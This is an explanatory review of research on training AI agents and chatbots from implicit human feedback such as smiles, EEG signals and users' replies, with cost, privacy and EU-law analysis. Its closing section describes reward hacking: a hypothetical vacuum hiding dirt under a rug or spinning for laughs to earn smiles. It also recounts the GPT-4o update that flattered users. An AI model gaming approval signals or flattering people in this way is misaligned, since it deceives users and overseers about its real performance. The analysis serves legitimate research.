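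More data can make the result worse when the errors lean in one direction. Suppose an owner smiles at a robot vacuum's failures because they are funny, so treating smiles as praise is right only 40% of the time. A majority vote of 40 reactions will then be wrong about 90% of the time, and each extra month of smiles will strengthen the false conclusion that the owner likes the failures.

The smiles still contain information, since 1 − H(0.4) equals 1 − H(0.6). The vacuum could use them by reversing the signal, but it would first have to detect that this owner smiles at failures. To do that, it has to compare the smiles with something else, such as a task with a known reward or a few presses of a "bad" button. A small amount of deliberate feedback can therefore help much more than its few bits would on their own, because it can correct the interpretation of thousands of reactions.

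### Gestures, voice and gaze

Adding a different kind of signal can help more than adding more of the same kind if the two have different sources of error. For example, a toothache can make the owner of a robot vacuum frown, but it probably doesn't affect whether they shake their head at the vacuum.

Some gestures are also much more informative than others. If we treat the average counts from Hayes and colleagues' dance study as probabilities, and assume that mistakes are as common as successes, checking for a head shake provides about 0.09 bits per demonstration. Frowns were far more common than head shakes, but checking for one provides only about 0.08 bits because people also frowned at correct dancing. Checking for a smile provides about 0.01 bits. These are rough figures from a small study, and we can't simply add the first two, since an annoyed person may frown and shake their head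 at once.

EMPATHIC's mapping already used head movements along with facial measurements, however, so adding them would not improve its modest results.

The voice can be clearer than the face, mostly because it can contain words. Spoken remarks triggered some of the detections by Stiber and colleagues' robot arm, though fewer than facial expressions did. It's harder to judge how much tone of voice helps. The follow-up to GELI gave a language model the pitch and loudness of the listener's voice along with nods and facial expressions, so comparing that version with a text-only one doesn't isolate the effect of tone. A robot vacuum would also have to detect a sigh over the noise of its motor.

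Gaze is probably most useful for working out what a reaction is about. Take the owner who frowns about the vacuum once an hour and about a laptop five times an hour. Suppose this owner is looking at the vacuum during 80% of the frowns it causes and 10% of those the laptop causes. If the vacuum ignores frowns that occur while the owner is looking elsewhere, it keeps an average of 0.8 relevant frowns and 0.5 irrelevant ones an hour, so the share of frowns that are about the vacuum rises from 17% to 62%.

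Those percentages are invented, and the available experiments provide limited evidence about gaze. Candon and colleagues' Space Invaders study added gaze, head and facial measurements to the survey answers all at once, so it doesn't show how much gaze contributed to the small changes in the scores.

### Brain activity

An error-related potential is the brain's involuntary response to noticing a mistake. Electroencephalography (EEG) can detect it through electrodes on the scalp, and politeness or an inexpressive face shouldn't hide it.

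Kim and colleagues used existing EEG recordings of 12 people watching a real robot act unexpectedly. They trained a small neural network to estimate the probability that a two-second stretch of EEG contained an error-related potential, and tested it on people whose recordings were not in the training data. For most people, it was right 70–90% of the time. If errors and correct actions were equally common, each estimate would provide 0.12 to 0.53 bits, roughly 4 to 18 times as much information as a reaction that is right 60% of the time.

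A simulated robot arm had to pick up a can and carry it past four obstacles. The brain signal contributed a reward of 1 − p, which was high when the network detected no error. The agent also received the sparse reward, which covered success and collisions. The dense reward added credit for staying close to an ideal path.

| Reward | Success rate, late in training | Path efficiency (ideal length ÷ actual length) |
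|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0% | 0.60 |
| Sparse and brain signals | 39% | 0.59 |
| Dense, designed by hand | 54% | 0.74 |

The rise from 0% to 39% is a large effect for such a noisy signal. Kim and colleagues call the result comparable to the dense reward, which is a little generous given the 15-point gap, although the success rates varied so much that the size of the gap is uncertain. When they raised the brain signal's weight from the default of 0.1 to 0.7, the agent learned faster and received more reward.

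However, none of the 12 people saw the simulated arm. The program replayed their old recordings while the arm moved, and Kim and colleagues don't explain how it chose which recording to play when. If it played an "error" recording whenever some rule classed a movement as bad, that rule was in effect a hand-written reward, and the EEG only added realistic noise. In that case, the experiment is good evidence that an agent can tolerate this much noise, but weak evidence that it could learn what an observer wants from live brain signals. A master's thesis, Kim (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, describes the same experiment, so it isn't independent confirmation.

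The original recordings required a 32-electrode cap. Kim and colleagues don't report how long it took to fit or how people felt about wearing it, but such caps usually need conductive gel under each electrode. In the time it takes to prepare the cap, an owner could press a "bad" button many times.

### What people write to chatbots

Chatbots offer the best test of whether more data makes up for weak signals. People have written millions of replies to them without meaning to train anything, and these replies should be easier to learn from than facial reactions because they are in words and usually refer to the chatbot's last answer.

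Much of the research uses WildChat, a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations from people who got free access in exchange for sharing their logs. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) and *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) both used language models to classify its messages. The table leaves out the first message of each conversation, which can't contain feedback.

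| Follow-up message | Jin and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks or praise | 2% | 1% |
| Complaint, correction or other critical feedback | 36% | 17% |
| Same request again, with nothing added | 7% | Not counted separately |
| No clear verdict, such as a new request | 55% | 82% |

Both studies found that people rarely say thank you. They disagree about how often people criticise, probably because Jin and colleagues counted refined or clarified requests as feedback, while Peng and colleagues looked for more explicit signs. So the amount of implicit feedback found in a fixed set of conversations depends on how feedback is defined.

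Finding the feedback is also error-prone. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand and compared their labels with those of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Only 61% of the messages the model flagged were feedback, and it found only 36% of all the feedback. A stronger classifier should do better. Peng and colleagues used one, checked 200 of its labels by hand, and found it was usually right about praise and complaints.

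Even accurately labeled praise can be an unreliable training signal. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some people were thanking the chatbot for answering requests it should have refused, and a chatbot trained on that praise would learn to answer more of them.

### Training on the replies

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt at this scale in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, with 3.1 million messages that people had sent to BlenderBot, a public chatbot from Meta. They trained classifiers to predict whether someone would reply to a given answer, reply at length, or reply joyfully. BlenderBot then wrote 20 possible answers each time and used the one with the highest classifier score. Crowd workers compared these answers with the original chatbot's, and a language model checked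 them for bad behaviour.

| What the classifier favoured | Lead over the original, in percentage points | Controversial answers | Unfriendly answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original BlenderBot) | | 17% | 9% |
| Any reply | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| A reply of at least 20 words | +12 | 17% | 12.5% |
| A joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% |

Whether somebody replied is the easiest of these signals to collect, but it was useless because people reply both when they are interested and when a chatbot has insulted them. More conversations would have helped the classifier predict replies better, including angry ones. Using joyful replies as the signal instead worked much better and halved the share of controversial answers.

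Later studies tried to use the content of people's feedback as well as whether it was positive or negative. Liu and colleagues took WildChat conversations in which a user had complained and asked GPT-4o-mini to write a better answer, sometimes showing it the complaint and sometimes not. They trained two small models from 2023, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate the new answers. As a control, they did the same with random conversations. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short, two-part questions, and WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. Higher scores are better on both.

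| Training answers | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 3.1 | 26 | −19 |
| Random conversations, written afresh | 6.2 | 6.0 | 29 | 56 |
| After complaints, written afresh | 6.4 | 5.8 | 28 | 52 |
| After complaints, using the complaint | 6.9 | 6.3 | 23 | 32 |

Training on the complaints raised Mistral's WildBench score by 51 points, but training on random conversations, the control, raised it by 75, so the benefit came from imitating a stronger model. Compared with the control, using the complaints helped on the short questions and hurt on the hard ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess users' unspoken wishes may make a model follow detailed instructions less closely.

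Jin and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, revise its own unsatisfactory answers using the person's next message, rather than relying on a stronger teacher model. They then trained it to prefer the revisions. Without filtering, this added only 2.5 points on a test built from WildChat conversations and 3.3 on standard tests. When a reward model first removed poor examples, the gains were 23.4 and 17.7 points.

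The filter is therefore responsible for most of the improvement, but it took extra data to build, since reward models of this kind usually learn from large numbers of deliberate comparisons between answers. People's messages made a smaller difference. On the WildChat test, a judge (OpenAI's o3) preferred the untrained model's answer to ChatGPT's original one 32.5% of the time. This rose to 46.3% when Llama rewrote its answers without seeing the complaints, and to 52.0% when it saw them. On two standard tests, seeing the complaints added about one point or less.

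Peng and colleagues have the best evidence that more data can make up for weak reactions. They discarded the messages with no clear verdict, kept 186,000 examples, and trained a reward model to predict how satisfied people would be with an answer. On the hardest part of one standard test, it chose the better of two answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best conventional reward model they tried. It did worse on another test (86.0% against 95.1%). Using it to train Llama-3.1-8B raised that model's average score over six tests from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when they used a conventional reward model.

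The same project also had systematic errors. People often complain when a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, so some correct refusals were marked as bad answers in the raw data. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 such cases, about 0.3% of the data. Without this correction, the smaller version of the reward model preferred a refusal for only 28.5% of dangerous requests, instead of 90.4%. The errors had such a large effect because they all penalized refusals of dangerous requests, and there was too little correct feedback on such requests to outweigh them. The same number of errors scattered at random among the 186,000 examples would hardly have mattered.

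Both projects also found that a fixed amount of data works better when it comes from many people rather than a few. Jin and colleagues got better results from 1,268 users than from 10. This fits the formula for correlated errors, because messages from one person share that person's habits, while the habits of a thousand people partly cancel out.

### Learning from each word

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) presents a method that does not need the classifier. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted one word.

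The method shows the model this complaint and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each part of its original answer. The part yᵢ gets the score

Aᵢ = log [ P(yᵢ | conversation, complaint, earlier parts) / P(yᵢ | conversation, earlier parts) ].

Suppose the model gives a comma after "YES" a probability of 0.6 originally and 0.06 with the complaint in its context. The comma scores log 0.1 = −2.3, so training makes it less likely. "YES" keeps roughly the same probability, so training barely changes it. This does much to solve credit assignment, which a frown can't do, because the complaint specifies what was wrong and the model can already interpret it.

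Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 existing real conversations with other developers' chatbots, without labels or filtering by a reward model. The gains were small. Scores on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose by 0.9 to 8.2 points. On four other tests, no score moved by more than 2.5 points, and one fell by 1.2.

Companies can collect far more than that. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, on its customers' behaviour. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe releasing a new version as often as every five hours, each based on billions of tokens (words and pieces of words) from real use. In a comparison between versions, customers using the newer one sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages and kept 2.28% more of the model's edits. Jackson and colleagues call the training signal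 noisy and say they need large batches of data to see progress. Still, a kept edit is a better signal than a smile, because the customer has usually had some chance to find out whether the code works.

### When politeness looks like success

In most of these studies, researchers collected the feedback once and then trained a model on it. An agent that keeps learning affects its own future data, so a few early mistakes can multiply. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, simulated this with a small language model that shopped online for simulated customers, attempting 30 tasks a day. Every night the model trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful. When the judge knew the true outcomes, the model's score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there.

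A second judge saw only the customer's request and reaction. The simulated customers were often polite, and some responded to a failure by thanking the model for trying and leaving. In three of five runs, the judge mistook one to three of these goodbyes for praise on the first night. The model's score dropped to 3 or lower the next day and never recovered. It had learned not to buy anything, so nearly everything it did from then on was a failure that customers could again respond to politely.

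Kongsilp then built a more cautious judge, which first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite goodbyes and complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier version. One run still collapsed after a single misread goodbye, but the other four scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks.

Because this judge was cautious, it accepted only about two attempts a day, while the judge with access to the outcomes accepted about 20. By day 60 the four surviving runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though at least 90% of the examples they had learned from were correct. Kongsilp doesn't know why. The runs may have had too few examples, but in an earlier experiment most runs with even fewer kept their gains for two weeks.

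In a separate test, the model handled bookings and orders for customers who couldn't see whether it had changed the company's records correctly, so they often thanked it sincerely after it had failed. The cautious judge interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. After learning from the judge's decisions, the larger of two models completed 4% of its test tasks, down from 23%. Some of that decline had another cause, because the same model also fell to 13% when it trained only on true successes. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance.

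The 80% figure is harder to explain away. A better classifier wouldn't have lowered it, because the customers were wrong about what had happened, and all in the same direction. The owner of a robot vacuum can make the same mistake by smiling at a hall that looks spotless when there is dirt under the rug.

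## Whether the signal costs people nothing

A weak signal may still be worth collecting if it places no burden on people. An owner who would have scowled at a robot vacuum anyway gives feedback without extra effort. But scowling on purpose takes effort, volunteers have to provide the facial reactions used to train the mapping, and a guest may not want the vacuum's camera to record their face.

### Faces made on purpose

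Several early systems relied on people who made expressions deliberately. Broekens (2007), in *Affect and Learning*, had an observer act as a parent to a simulated robot, showing approval or disapproval of its actions through facial expressions to a camera. Software classified the expressions as positive or negative and added the result to the rewards the robot got from its environment. The robot learned faster with this extra signal. However, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, note that each expression had a fixed value and that the software needed nine stickers on the observer's face.

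In *Face valuing*, Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016) tested a simulated gripper with one well-trained user and asked that user to be as expressive as possible. The agent had to choose the right grip for each object. When it behaved badly, the user pressed a button that gave it a reward of −5 and sent it back to the start. The agent learned to predict future reward from 23 points around the user's eyebrows and mouth.

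When every object was new, this agent needed an average of 137 button presses over 15 objects, compared with 624 for an agent that couldn't see the face. The comparison favours the agent with the camera, because the other agent knew each object only by an identity number and could apply very little of what it learned from one object to the next. The agent with the camera learned to try one grip after another until the user made an approving expression. The user therefore pressed the button less often but had to make a deliberate expression for every object.

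In *DQN-TAMER* (2018), Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues used a person's facial expressions to train a small robot car in a maze. Software sorted the expressions into eight categories, with "happy" counted as +1 and anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness each counted as −1. It confused positive and negative expressions about 15% of the time. Arakawa and colleagues call this implicit feedback, but Cui and colleagues list it among systems that asked people to teach with their faces. The car reportedly learned well, but the paper gives no figures for it, and the main experiments used simulated observers.

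Their method could at least shorten the time somebody has to watch. The agent adds together two estimates of each action's value, one learned from the person's feedback and one from the task's own reward, and gradually reduces the weight of the first, halving it about every 6,900 steps. In simulations where the feedback stopped after 30 episodes, the agent kept improving. But this requires a task with its own reward, and a robot vacuum has no such reward for treating a rug the way its owner prefers.

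### What changes when people pose

Li and colleagues studied 561 visitors to the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam to measure how much posing matters. They were aged 6 to 72 and came in groups of up to four, usually families or friends. Each visitor spent up to 15 minutes training an agent to play a version of Super Mario Bros. They pressed one key for good behaviour and another for bad, and the agent learned from these key presses using TAMER.

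Li and colleagues told some visitors that the agent would also learn from their faces, with happy expressions counting as reward and sad ones as punishment. In fact, only the keys trained the agent, because the researchers couldn't interpret faces accurately enough in real time. Some visitors also saw a leaderboard with the names and scores of the others in their group. Combining the two variations gave four conditions. The researchers excluded 63 people, including some who had pressed the keys at random or interrupted their relatives, which left 498.

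Only 254 of the 498 participants were asked to teach with their faces, although Cui and colleagues describe this as a study in which participants were asked to do so. The other 244 provide a useful comparison.

In all four conditions, visitors gave much less feedback later than at first. Learning from faces is meant to solve this problem. Visitors who thought the agent could see their faces pressed the feedback keys about as often as the others.

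Software measured expressiveness by tracking 512 points on each face and calculating how much they moved in the second before and after each key press. The instruction to use facial expressions made people move their mouths more. The leaderboard increased movement across almost the whole face. Its effect may have been larger than the instruction's, but the two differed significantly only around the eyebrows.

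Li and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict from the same two seconds of video which key the person had pressed. They used about 207,000 key presses and always tested the network on people whose data it hadn't been trained on. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

| Condition | "Good" presses identified | "Bad" presses identified | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither instruction nor leaderboard | 62% | 69% | 66% |
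| Instruction to use the face | 65% | 73% | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 75% | 70% | 73% |
| Both | 79% | 75% | 78% |

If the two keys are equally common, a signal that is right 66% of the time provides about 0.075 bits, and one that is right 78% of the time provides about 0.24 bits. The faces in the last condition therefore carried about three times as much information as those in the first.

Most of that improvement came from the leaderboard, which raised accuracy by 7 or 8 percentage points, while the instruction raised it by 4 or 5. This is encouraging for implicit feedback because it suggests that people can show more informative expressions without posing if they care enough about the outcome, although it may be hard to get a family to care that much about a chore such as vacuuming.

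Even the 66% may overstate what an agent could learn from spontaneous reactions. These visitors were concentrating on training the agent, and someone pressing "bad" may frown to match.

To test whether an agent could learn from the faces, Li and colleagues replayed the recordings and trained new agents on them, replacing each key press with the network's prediction. In the first three conditions, the predictions worked only a little better than random feedback. In the condition with both the instruction and the leaderboard, the agents scored about 10, compared with about 20 for agents that learned from the actual key presses, recorded only as good or bad. Li and colleagues call these results close. Finishing a level is worth 100 points, so neither group can have finished many levels.

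Performance also fell partway through, partly because visitors had started teaching Mario to do things that earn no points, such as picking up mushrooms. Agents could recover if they learned from the original key presses, which TAMER had combined into stronger and weaker scores. Feedback labeled only as good or bad wasn't enough for them to recover, even when every label was accurate. Li and colleagues therefore suggest predicting how strong the feedback is.

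The simulation has two important limits. The network analyzed a face only when the person had pressed a key, so key presses still determined when the agent learned. The visitors had also been watching the agent they trained with the keys, so their expressions weren't responses to what the new agent would have done.

The study is good evidence that a network can learn something from strangers' faces, but weak evidence that this saves those people effort. The simulated agents did best with people who posed facial expressions as well as pressing keys, and posing may be tiring. Li and colleagues gave visitors no practice session because they worried that people would get tired of making expressions.

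### The cost of building a reaction mapping

EMPATHIC doesn't require people to pose expressions, but learning its mapping from facial reactions to rewards required 17 paid observers and a task with known rewards. Li and colleagues didn't need known rewards because visitors' key presses served as labels, but they used up to 125 hours of the visitors' time.

A company pays this cost once, while owners pay for demonstrations every time they want to teach something new. Let F be the time it takes to build the mapping, d the time an owner needs to demonstrate one preference, and r the time the owner still spends on that preference when the vacuum learns from reactions. The mapping saves time overall after

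n = F / (d − r)

preferences, counted across all owners.

Suppose it takes 200 hours to recruit and film observers, label the recordings and train the mapping, and half an hour to demonstrate a preference.

| What the owner does when the vacuum learns from reactions | Owner's time per preference | Time saved | Preferences needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 minutes | 30 minutes | 400 |
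| Spends 10 minutes pressing buttons to correct misreadings | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 600 |
| Does the same, but has to demonstrate half the preferences anyway | 25 minutes | 5 minutes | 2,400 |

A laboratory with one robot would do better to use demonstrations. A company with 10,000 robot vacuums could spread the 200 hours across them, at 72 seconds each, and would exceed even the highest of these thresholds if each owner had one preference to teach.

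The result also depends on how long the alternative takes. If the owner could communicate each preference with a six-minute critique, a mapping that needed no help would start to save time overall after 2,000 preferences, while one that needed ten minutes of button presses for each preference never would.

Training a separate mapping for each owner would take more work per owner because the company couldn't train one mapping and reuse it for everyone. If an owner spends an hour being filmed and then saves 20 minutes on each preference the robot learns, they get the hour back after three preferences. That seems worthwhile for a robot that does many jobs around the house, but probably not for a robot vacuum.

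### A camera on the face

Demonstrating a route to a robot vacuum takes only the owner's time, but a vacuum that learns from facial reactions also records children, guests and cleaners, who may never want to teach it anything. It keeps recording them for as long as it is in use, even when it has little left to learn.

Processing the video inside the vacuum and keeping only the mapping's estimates would reduce the risk of a leak, but it wouldn't satisfy a guest who objects to the vacuum analyzing their reactions at all.

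Consent creates a further problem, because people who know what the camera is for may start to pose. Cui and colleagues got participants' consent to film them but left the full explanation for a debriefing afterwards. Li and colleagues also got consent, from parents for anyone under 18, told some participants that the agent could see their faces, and debriefed people afterwards. A debriefing makes sense at the end of an experiment, but customers may use a robot vacuum for years, so a company has to tell them at the start why it is filming them.

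### Whether European law allows it

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education. Global Workplace Law and Policy's *The prohibition of AI emotion recognition technologies in the workplace* (2025) describes limited exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Companies that break the ban risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

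A robot vacuum at home is mostly outside the ban, though the home may also be a workplace for a cleaner or a nanny. A robot learning to navigate busy hospital corridors is a harder case, because its camera would film nurses at work as well as visitors. The medical exception probably wouldn't apply, since choosing a less annoying route isn't a medical purpose, even in a hospital. A factory robot arm that stopped when a worker looked frightened might qualify for the safety exception, but one that learned how the worker likes to receive parts probably wouldn't.

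It is less clear whether the ban covers a system that predicts reward without labeling an emotion. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), a law firm's guide, explains that a system counts as emotion recognition only if it infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. A chatbot that learns from the wording of an employee's complaint should therefore be outside the ban. Measurements of facial movements are much more likely to count as biometric data.

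Under the Act's preamble, detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile or a frown, is emotion recognition only if the system uses it to infer an emotion. A program that only counts frowns would be legal under this test. But the preamble also lists satisfaction as an emotion, and a program that uses frowns to estimate how much a worker dislikes the robot's behaviour comes close to inferring dissatisfaction.

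A company could reply that a mapping like EMPATHIC's predicts events, such as whether a bus has just hit a parked car. This reasonably describes the training task, where events in the game determine the reward. It's less convincing after training, when the agent uses the mapping to infer what the person thinks of an event. The argument would be weaker still for the system that Arakawa and colleagues built, because it labels faces as happy or angry before turning them into rewards.

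The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) favour a narrow interpretation of the Act's prohibitions, according to Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines*. That interpretation would help the company, but the guidelines aren't binding, as Pingen (2025) points out in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The question appears to be untested in court as of December 2026. Given the size of the fines, a cautious company would probably avoid using reward-predicting cameras on employees or students. The Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, so experiments like EMPATHIC could continue.

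The EU amended the Act in 2026 with the Digital Omnibus but kept the ban on emotion recognition. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the Omnibus delays some requirements, simplifies others for smaller organisations and adds restrictions on uses such as intimate deepfakes. Raposo (2026), who criticises the Act's demands on high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the main effect of the changes was delay. The Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk even where it is legal, so companies that want to use it in homes will still have to meet those demands.

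### Reward models that watch the robot

Designers can also save people's effort by pointing the camera at the robot and having a large pretrained model judge its behaviour. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods that use such models. A person specifies the task with a sentence, a picture of the goal or a demonstration. Depending on the method, the model may then estimate whether the robot succeeded, how much of the task is done, or which of two attempts was better.

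These models don't need to identify what a frown is about, and they can work when nobody is in the room, but they make mistakes. Liang and colleagues tested 27 of them on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best could rank complete attempts well enough to select good ones and filter out bad ones. But their moment-by-moment scores depended more on how far along the attempt was than on the state of the task. Such a model might keep giving a high score after a robot puts a can in the bin and then knocks it out. None of the models indicated when the camera had missed the decisive moment.

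A more basic limitation is that these models have no information about what a particular person prefers. In Liang and colleagues' notation, a model computes its score as F(g, e), where g is the task description and e is the evidence of what the robot did. The person's own reward function, Rᴴ, isn't an input. If two owners both write "pick up the crumbs", a vacuum that crosses the rug gets the same score in both homes, even if only one owner minds a tangled fringe. With no penalty for tangles, the vacuum would cross every time, as in the earlier rug example.

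An owner who doesn't want the fringe tangled could say so in the instruction. That is deliberate guidance, but it takes only a few seconds and doesn't require a camera on anybody's face. For preferences that people can easily put into words, it is probably better than learning from reactions.

Reactions are more useful for preferences that people don't think to mention. An owner may not realise that the vacuum's noise is a problem until it wakes the baby. A model that watches the robot could also make reactions easier to interpret. If it detected that the fringe was tangled, the owner's frown could help show whether the tangle matters. The household would still have to accept a camera watching their faces.

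## What happens when an agent is rewarded for pleasing reactions

A robot vacuum that detects its owner's smiles with a camera can treat them as evidence of what the owner wants, or it can treat producing smiles as its goal. The two approaches give similar results while the vacuum is bad at getting smiles, but very different results once it is good at it.

### Evidence or goal

Suppose a designer gives the vacuum +1 for each smile and −1 for each frown. The table uses invented figures to compare four ways the vacuum could deal with a dirty hall. The last column gives the reward under the owner's reward function, which the vacuum can't observe.

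| What the vacuum does | Smiles | Frowns | Average reward from the face | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans the whole hall | 20% | 0% | 0.2 | 10 |
| Cleans half and leaves the rest in view | 5% | 25% | −0.2 | 5 |
| Cleans half and pushes the rest under the rug | 20% | 0% | 0.2 | 4 |
| Tangles itself in the fringe and spins | 50% | 10% | 0.4 | −4 |

A robot vacuum that maximises reward from its owner's facial expressions will spin in the fringe of a rug if that makes the owner laugh. If the owner stops laughing at this, the vacuum will hide the dirt rather than clean the whole hall, because hiding it earns the same reward in less time.

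A vacuum that uses smiles as evidence tries to maximise the last column. The owner's laugh matters only if it changes the vacuum's estimate of how much the owner minds tangles. If owners who mind tangles laugh at the spinning as often as owners who don't, the laugh doesn't change that estimate, and the vacuum has no reason to spin again. The vacuum also has a record of dirt under the rug that the owner can't see, so it can attribute the smile to the hall looking clean.

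This kind of vacuum can't expect to gain by trying to get approving faces either. In the earlier example, a frown after a tangle raised the probability that the owner cares about the rug from 50% to 86%, and a blank face lowered it to 31%. A frown was 35% likely, so the average probability after seeing the owner's face is 0.35 × 86% + 0.65 × 31%, or about 50%, the same as before. This holds for any reaction, provided the vacuum's probabilities are right.

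That condition is hard to meet, since EMPATHIC's reaction mapping gives a grin the same score whether the person is grinning at a clean hallway or at a fall. An agent that keeps adjusting its policy to raise those scores is pursuing smiles, even if its designers think of them as evidence. Cui and colleagues allow for adjusting the policy directly in this way, but their live test was safer because the bus could only choose among six rankings of three objects. It could be wrong about which object was the passenger, but none of the rankings rewarded it for amusing the person watching.

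### Sketches that make people smile

Rewarding an agent for people's reactions can work well when pleasing them is most of the task. Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) used viewers' facial expressions in *Learning via social awareness* to improve Sketch RNN, a neural network that draws simple pictures of things such as cats and crabs. Sketch RNN turns a list of 128 numbers, z, into a drawing, so changing the numbers changes the drawing.

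To find out which expressions to count, the researchers first ran a pilot study in which seven people rated 30 sketches while a webcam recorded their faces. Software measured each expression relative to the person's average face. Ratings correlated positively with contentment (0.58) and amusement (0.55), and negatively with concentration (−0.58) and sadness (−0.41).

Then 28 people viewed 334 sketches through a web app. One network, D, learned to predict from z how favourable a viewer's expression would be. A second network, G, learned to change z into a new list, z′, with a more favourable prediction, by minimising −log D(z′). The goal was to increase amusement and contentment and reduce concentration and sadness.

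Two double-blind tests compared the new sketches with the original network's. In the first, with 76 people and 536 sketches, the new ones drew significantly more amusement and less sadness. Contentment and concentration also changed in the intended direction, but not significantly. In the second, 79 people chose between pairs of sketches and preferred the new ones 2,843 times to 1,770 (62%). Each person made dozens of choices, and the reported p-value (below 0.0001) treats them all as independent, but the lead is large.

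This is some of the best evidence that facial reactions can improve what a program does, because people's stated preferences matched their facial reactions. The method also worked despite many irrelevant smiles. Viewers smiled at the idea of an AI making drawings and at their own faces on the webcam, and one smiled broadly at a scribble. Such smiles probably occurred for good and bad sketches alike, so they added noise without favouring bad drawings.

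The program had little opportunity to earn reward without drawing better. It could only draw, and it learned from one fixed set of recordings, so it couldn't try new ways of getting reactions from people and see which worked. However, the cats it drew did end up with larger, smiling faces, and some viewers may just have been smiling back.

Jaques and colleagues also suggest that an AI agent motivated by people's expressed satisfaction "will be less likely to take actions against human interest". That claim goes far beyond what the sketch results can support, and later experiments with chatbots give good reasons to doubt it.

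### A car that steers towards smiles

In *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning*, Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor (2019) used smiles to help a simulated car explore a maze. Five people drove around the maze for about 11 minutes each, with no instruction except to explore, while a webcam recorded them. A neural network then learned to predict from the view ahead how likely a driver was to smile.

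The car already had a policy that imitated a human driver. At each moment it now chose the steering angle a with the highest value of

f(x, a) + γh(x, a),

where x is the view ahead, f is the probability that the imitation policy gives to that angle, h is the predicted smile, and γ = 6 sets how much smiles count. (This γ is a weight, not the discount factor.) The researchers compared this car with one that used imitation alone and one that used a prediction of drivers' fight-or-flight responses instead of smiles. Each drove for 2,000 seconds, restarting at a random place after every crash.

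| Policy | Time before a crash | Area covered per run | Area covered per second | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 53 seconds | 727 m² | 13.8 m² | 38 |
| Imitation and predicted smiles | 80 seconds | 1,059 m² | 13.3 m² | 27 |
| Imitation and predicted fight-or-flight response | 88 seconds | 953 m² | 10.9 m² | 23 |

With the smile signal, the car drove 51% longer before crashing than with imitation alone, covered 46% more ground per run, and had 29% fewer crashes. It covered slightly less ground per second, so the extra distance came from driving longer before crashing. The fight-or-flight signal prevented even more crashes, but that car covered less ground.

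The images the car collected were also useful for training other vision systems. A system that labels the parts of a scene reached the same accuracy with about half as many runs. Those runs were about 50% longer, so the saving in driving time was probably closer to a quarter.

These results are less reliable than the sketching ones. The researchers chose the value of γ by running the same kind of driving test, and the difference between 38 and 27 crashes in about half an hour of driving could be partly luck. The car also drove without an audience, using a fixed prediction of other people's smiles, so it couldn't learn that someone watching might enjoy a crash.

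### The GPT-4o update

A chatbot has millions of users and far more ways to please them. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

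OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the GPT‑4o update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

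OpenAI's tests before the release had the same weakness as the training. If a model has learned to win approval, a test that measures approval will make it look better than it is. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users.

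The episode is relevant to the general problem of rewarding an agent for approval in the moment, which a thumbs-up and a smile both express. It is only indirect evidence about faces, because people give thumbs ratings deliberately. It is also unclear how much the ratings contributed, because the same update changed how the model used memory and recent information.

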